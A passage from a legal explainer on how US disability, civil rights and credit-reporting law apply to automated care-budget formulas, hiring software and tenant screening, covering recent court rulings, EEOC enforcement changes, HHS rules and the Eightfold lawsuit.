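Title II's remedies come from the same source as section 504's, and most lower courts have applied *Cummings* to Title II as well. Title I is different because Congress listed emotional pain among the losses its damages cover.

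The rule has an odd effect on care budgets. Suppose a state wrongly cuts two people's care by 10 hours a week for 26 weeks. One of them pays a neighbour $25 an hour to fill the gap and can claim

$$10 \times 26 \times 25 = 6{,}500$$

dollars. The other can't afford a neighbour, goes to bed in her clothes and spends six months afraid of falling. She has no bills to show a judge. Some courts still award money for a lost opportunity, but her claim is weaker than that of the person who suffered less.

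To get damages, a plaintiff usually has to show that the agency acted with deliberate indifference, meaning that it disregarded a strong likelihood that it was violating someone's rights. A plaintiff doesn't have to show this to get an injunction. A letter to the agency can help prove deliberate indifference. If a recipient wrote in March that the questionnaire had no question about seizures at night, and the agency used it unchanged in July to cut her budget, the agency can't easily deny that it knew about the gap.

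Some courts had required schoolchildren to prove much more than other people who bring disability claims. A girl with a rare form of epilepsy asked her Minnesota school district for evening lessons because she has too many seizures in the morning to attend school. The lower courts rejected her claims because she hadn't shown "bad faith or gross misjudgment", according to Chief Justice Roberts's opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Americans with Disability Act*. In her case, *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that pupils need to meet only the standards that apply to other disability claims, according to SCOTUSblog's *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools, Independent School District No. 279*. A summary by the Iowa Legislature explains that the justices found no basis in the text of the law for the extra requirement.

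This helps a pupil whose school relies on software to decide what support to offer, but everybody else could still face a stricter standard. The district had also argued that if the standards must be equal, every plaintiff should have to prove bad faith. The Court declined to consider this argument because the district had raised it too late, the law firm LCW reports. Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh wrote separately that they would be willing to consider it in another case. Few claims about a care formula would succeed under such a rule, because officials who don't understand their own formula are rarely acting in bad faith.

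### Medicaid rights that only Washington can enforce

Care recipients often also claim that the state broke the Medicaid Act. They bring this claim under section 1983, a civil rights statute that lets people sue officials who violate their federal rights. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), a patient, Julie Edwards, used section 1983 after South Carolina excluded her preferred clinic from Medicaid. She relied on the Act's provision that patients may use any qualified provider. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three.

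According to the Congressional Research Service's *High Court Rejects Private Challenges to Medicaid Provider Requirements* (2025), the decision concerns only the provision on choosing a provider. Under its broader reasoning, a law that sets conditions for federal money gives people enforceable rights only if Congress clearly said so, and when a state ignores the conditions, the federal government's usual remedy is to withhold the money. States can now use that reasoning against other parts of the Medicaid Act, including those on prompt services and fair hearings, which many courts used to let patients enforce.

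*Medina* doesn't affect the due process claim that won Idaho's recipients an explanation of their budgets, because section 1983 covers constitutional rights as well as statutory ones. The Tennessee ruling on eligibility software is more open to challenge under *Medina*, because the judge based part of it on the Medicaid Act.

### Whether section 504 covers harm that nobody intended

Few agencies or hospitals choose software in order to exclude disabled people. Section 504 is therefore of limited use against software unless it also covers unintended harm, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it does.

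The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Alexander v. Choate* (1985). Tennessee had cut the hospital days Medicaid would pay for from 20 a year to 14. Among hospital patients, 27.4% of disabled people needed more than 14 days, compared with 7.8% of others. The Court assumed that section 504 covers some unintended harm, but ruled for Tennessee because disabled patients still had "meaningful access" to the same 14 days. A state could defend a secret care formula in a similar way, so a plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that the formula denies disabled people access to a service than by showing that it gives them less on average.

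In *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019), the appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan held that section 504 doesn't cover disparate impact at all. The appeals court for California and other western states disagreed in *Payan v. Los Angeles Community College District* (2021), letting blind students sue under both section 504 and Title II over unintended barriers in their college's websites and course materials. The Supreme Court agreed to decide the question in a case against the pharmacy chain CVS, but the parties withdrew it in November 2021, before argument.

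A blind patient in Los Angeles can therefore challenge a hospital's inaccessible check-in software as disparate impact, while a blind patient in Nashville has to describe the same problem as a refused accommodation or a failure to communicate effectively. The Nashville patient can often bring either of those claims, but must first have noticed the barrier and asked for something different, which is easier with a check-in screen than with a hidden score.

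Private plaintiffs also have trouble enforcing duties that exist only in a regulation. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't create a right to sue that Congress didn't. Several appeals courts have applied this to the paperwork that Title II requires. One held in *Iverson v. City of Boston* (2006) that disabled residents couldn't sue a city for failing to carry out the required self-evaluation, though at least one other court had allowed such a suit. In much of the country, therefore, only the federal government can enforce the self-evaluation requirement.

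### What the EEOC stopped doing

In January 2025, days after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its 2022 guidance on hiring software from its website. Seyfarth Shaw reports that the agency also withdrew a fact sheet on wearable technology at work and cut the jobs of many of the statisticians and labour economists it would have needed to analyse an algorithm.

The larger change came in September, when the EEOC told staff in an internal memo to close all charges based solely on unintentional discrimination (disparate impact) by the end of the month, with limited exceptions, and to send right-to-sue letters by October 31. Bloomberg Law obtained a copy of the memo (*EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges*, 2025). A worker who received a letter on the last day had until January 29, 2026, to find a lawyer and sue. One worker sued the EEOC for dropping her charge. According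 to the National Law Review, the memo covers every charge "premised solely on disparate impact liability", so a charge that also alleges a refused accommodation should stay open. This gives disabled applicants another reason to mention any refused accommodation alongside disparate impact.

The memo changed the agency's own work but not the ADA. Paretti points out in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* that workers can continue their cases on their own in federal court. Ruth still has to file a charge with the agency before suing, even if she expects it to close the charge immediately. Her lawyer can still bring a screen-out claim, and a judge can still find the withdrawn guidance persuasive.

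But she has lost the EEOC's investigation, which a private lawyer can't easily replace. An EEOC investigator can demand the vendor's records before any lawsuit, at no cost to the applicant, so she would know whether her pointer log helped her case before deciding whether to sue.

Many employers require workers, and some require applicants, to agree to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator instead of to court. The Supreme Court ruled in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a disability case about a cook fired after a seizure, that these agreements don't bind the EEOC, so it can still sue on their behalf. If the agency won't bring disparate-impact cases, people who signed such agreements may have no way to challenge an unintentionally discriminatory test in court.

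The EEOC continued to retreat in 2026. Littler (2026) reports that it filed about 97 lawsuits on the merits, under all the laws it enforces, in the fiscal year that ended in September. That is close to the previous year's number and part of a longer decline. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the agency as close to dropping decades-old guidelines on avoiding accidental discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines, which never applied to disability, so disabled applicants would lose little.

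State officials can do some of the enforcement instead. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that attorneys general from 14 states issued joint guidance on September 17, 2026, saying that disparate-impact liability remains valid and that they will enforce it. They were responding to a June 9 memo in which the Justice Department argued that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII. Title VII doesn't cover disability, so the department's argument doesn't directly apply to the ADA.

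### Two federal health rules

The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave patients further protection in 2024. Its rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals, insurers and others that receive HHS funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper flowcharts as well as machine learning. Since May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use disability, race, sex or age as a factor, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

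The duty would require a hospital to examine software that, for example, ranks patients for intensive care and lowers the score of anyone with a chronic condition, but it wouldn't require the hospital to tell the patient. Because the duty concerns tools that use disability as an input, a hospital might overlook one that relies on a proxy such as missed appointments. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but the decision didn't cover the provision on decision tools.

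The second rule updates HHS's regulations under section 504. It bars recipients of HHS money from denying treatment because of bias about disabled people's quality of life, and from denying or limiting treatment based on measures that discount the value of extending disabled people's lives. Texas and other states sued in 2024 to overturn the rule. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion on institutional care also undermines the rule's requirement to provide services in the most integrated setting.

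A patient could sue under either statute, but *Cummings* rules out damages for emotional distress under both. *Sandoval* makes it doubtful that a patient could sue a hospital merely for failing to review its tools. HHS can choose to enforce that duty.

### A duty to describe the room before the guest books

Hotels have a duty much closer to what disability advocates want from employers and software companies. Under 28 C.F.R. 36.302(e), in force since March 2012, a hotel must describe its accessible features "in enough detail to reasonably permit" disabled people to judge for themselves whether the hotel or a room meets their needs. A wheelchair user can learn before paying whether a room has a roll-in shower. The hotel must also hold the accessible room that the guest reserves, so that the guest gets the room described.

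How much detail the rule requires depends on what a disabled reader has to decide. In its guidance, the Justice Department suggested that a hotel built to modern accessibility standards could say so and add a few facts about each room, such as the type of shower, while an older hotel would need to describe its entrances and doorways. An employer following the same principle would tell applicants that the test has 40 screens, allows 1.5 seconds for each and requires a mouse. It couldn't shorten the description by citing a standard, as the modern hotel could, because there is no accepted standard for fair scoring.

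If a hotel leaves out accessibility information, someone has to sue, and that person may not have been harmed. Deborah Laufer, who uses a wheelchair and has impaired vision, searched hotel websites for missing accessibility information and filed more than 600 lawsuits, mostly against hotels where she had no plans to stay. To sue in federal court, she needed a concrete injury. In her case against a small inn in Maine, the federal appeals court in Boston held that she was injured when she didn't get information the law entitled her to. Other appeals courts had rejected the same argument.

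The Supreme Court took the case but didn't decide the question, so appeals courts still disagree. Laufer dropped her remaining suits after a court suspended one of her lawyers for misconduct, and the justices dismissed the case as moot in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023). Justice Thomas would have ruled that she had no standing because she was trying to enforce the law in general, not a right of her own.

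### When missing information counts as an injury

The Court's decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is the best indication of how it would answer. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell to him. The Court held that 1,853 people had standing because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it, so they couldn't recover damages.

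The class also complained that TransUnion had left the label out of the files it sent to people who asked for them, and had explained it only in a separate letter. The Court found that only Ramirez had shown an injury from this, because the others hadn't shown that they would have acted differently with the right information.

An applicant suing in federal court over a missing notice would have to show that its absence harmed her. Suppose an employer doesn't tell applicants that software will score their speech. An applicant who stutters and is rejected can say that she would have asked for a written interview if she had known. Someone who got the job can't show that kind of harm, and neither can someone who read the advertisement but never applied. Probably only the rejected applicant could sue, even though the employer broke the same rule in all three cases.

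State courts aren't bound by these limits and often have looser ones. A state legislature can let applicants sue in state court to enforce a notice law, but Colorado and Connecticut left enforcement to their attorneys general.

### The argument about serial lawsuits

Critics say that lawyers for plaintiffs like Laufer look for technical faults and settle quickly without improving access. Laufer's suspended lawyer had demanded $10,000 in fees per case for nearly identical complaints. Small hotels will often pay that because a defence costs more. The critics would prefer that businesses get notice and time to correct a fault before anyone can sue.

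Defenders of repeat plaintiffs reply that ordinary customers have little reason to sue under Title III, because they can't win damages and will have booked another hotel long before the case ends. No federal inspector checks hotel websites, so if repeat plaintiffs can't sue, they argue, many hotels will ignore the rule until someone complains. Civil rights groups have long used "testers", who pose as prospective tenants to detect discrimination, and the Supreme Court accepted their standing in a housing case, *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982).

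Enforcement depends heavily on private suits. Lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw counted about 8,800 Title III cases filed in federal courts in 2024, down from a peak of more than 11,000 in 2021. Most concerned buildings or websites. No public agency brings nearly as many disability cases. The EEOC files 97 suits a year, under a different part of the law.

Both sides have a point, and a notice law for automated systems would raise the same dispute. Anyone can check from home whether an employer has posted a notice, so serial plaintiffs would probably focus on missing notices rather than biased scoring, which takes experts to prove. A standard form that employers could copy would remove most of the easy targets, but it wouldn't stop employers from filling it in inaccurately.

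### A mother who asked for her son's file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already gives people rights over what a company reports about them, and they don't have to prove discrimination to use those rights. The Act covers reports for employment and housing as well as loans. An employer must give someone a copy of such a report before rejecting them because of it, and the company that wrote the report must let them see their file and dispute errors.

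Mikhail Arroyo's case shows how the right can fail a disabled person. He suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2015, and his mother Carmen, his court-appointed conservator, wanted him to move into her building in Connecticut. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, rejected him after a CoreLogic screening report showed "Record(s) Found". The letter explaining his rights never arrived. When Carmen Arroyo asked CoreLogic for the file, it told her to send a power of attorney, which her son lacked the legal capacity to sign.

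That December, she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. The charge had been withdrawn by April 2017, and Mikhail was allowed to move in that June, 14 months after the rejection. Neither company had taken responsibility for the decision. WinnResidential told the state's civil rights agency that it didn't know "the exact details" of each denial because it trusted CoreLogic's reports, while CoreLogic maintained that the landlord decided.

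After a trial, the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut awarded him $1,000 plus $3,000 in punitive damages in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023), because CoreLogic had asked for a document he couldn't produce. The Second Circuit reversed that award in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). Carmen Arroyo had sent a copy of her conservatorship certificate, which was valid only with an impressed seal, and the seal didn't show on the copy. CoreLogic eventually told her that a copy with a visible seal would do, but she never sent one. The judges concluded that she couldn't blame the earlier wrong instruction for her failure to get the file.

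This reading is harsh because a person who has been told for months that her document is the wrong one may well give up. Under it, anyone who requests data on behalf of a disabled relative is safer sending exactly what the company asks for, in writing, and keeping a copy.

Three other parts of the decision affect claims about automated systems:

- **The vendor didn't cause the rejection.** The judges agreed that a screening company can be liable under the Fair Housing Act. But WinnResidential had chosen which records counted and how far back to look, and it made the final decision. Software that applies criteria of its own, as the plaintiffs allege in the Workday case, might lead to a different result.
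- **One disabled person wasn't enough.** CoreLogic had never before received a request from a conservator, so the judges found no disparate impact on disabled people. One is enough for a screen-out claim against an employer under the ADA.
- **The advocacy group couldn't sue.** The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic and helping applicants. Following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the judges held that an organisation can't "spend its way into standing". A disability group that studies a vendor's documentation would generally need an injured member, or damage to its own services, to bring a case.

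In a footnote, however, the judges rejected CoreLogic's argument that a late disclosure harmed nobody. They found that Carmen Arroyo could have had the shoplifting charge dismissed sooner if she had had the file, and that this injury was enough for standing. Applicants who were not given a notice have a similar argument if they can identify a step it would have let them take.

### Whether a hiring score is a consumer report

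In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold, seeking to apply the same Act to hiring software. Eightfold's platform scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". In their complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that the platform uses data applicants never submitted, such as social media profiles, location and device activity, and that employers typically look only at applicants with high scores. Applicants can't see or correct the report. The plaintiffs don't allege discrimination, and a disabled applicant suing on the same theory wouldn't have to disclose a disability.

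The dispute depends on the definition of a consumer reporting agency, which is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them. A report can cover their "character" or "personal characteristics" as well as their debts. That wording could easily fit a score that labels someone a "team player" or an "introvert". Eightfold's score does this, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

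Eightfold answers that it is a software company. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that the Act doesn't cover software that analyses what applicants provide, for an employer's internal use. Eightfold added in July that it doesn't compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs quote Eightfold's own marketing, which describes analysing data from "career sites, job boards, and resume databases". This weakens Eightfold's argument but doesn't settle the matter, because a firm can train a model on public profiles and still score each applicant only on the resume they sent.

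In 2024 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a view close to the plaintiffs'. It wrote that a company could be covered if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers, or used data from other employers to produce the scores. FindLaw reports that the bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

The case began in a California state court and is now in federal court, where the judge had not ruled on Eightfold's motion by October 2026. The Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, as the National Law Review notes, so a class of one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. Liability on that scale would give a vendor a stronger reason to disclose its reports than any law now in force in the United States does. But under *TransUnion*, each member of the class would need a concrete injury to collect damages in federal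 court.

If Kistler and Bhaumik win, Ruth might be able to request her file from the company that made the game. The Act lets agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the files they show people, and the company would probably cite that exception to withhold her score. She needs the record of her pointer movements more, and the company would have a harder time withholding that.
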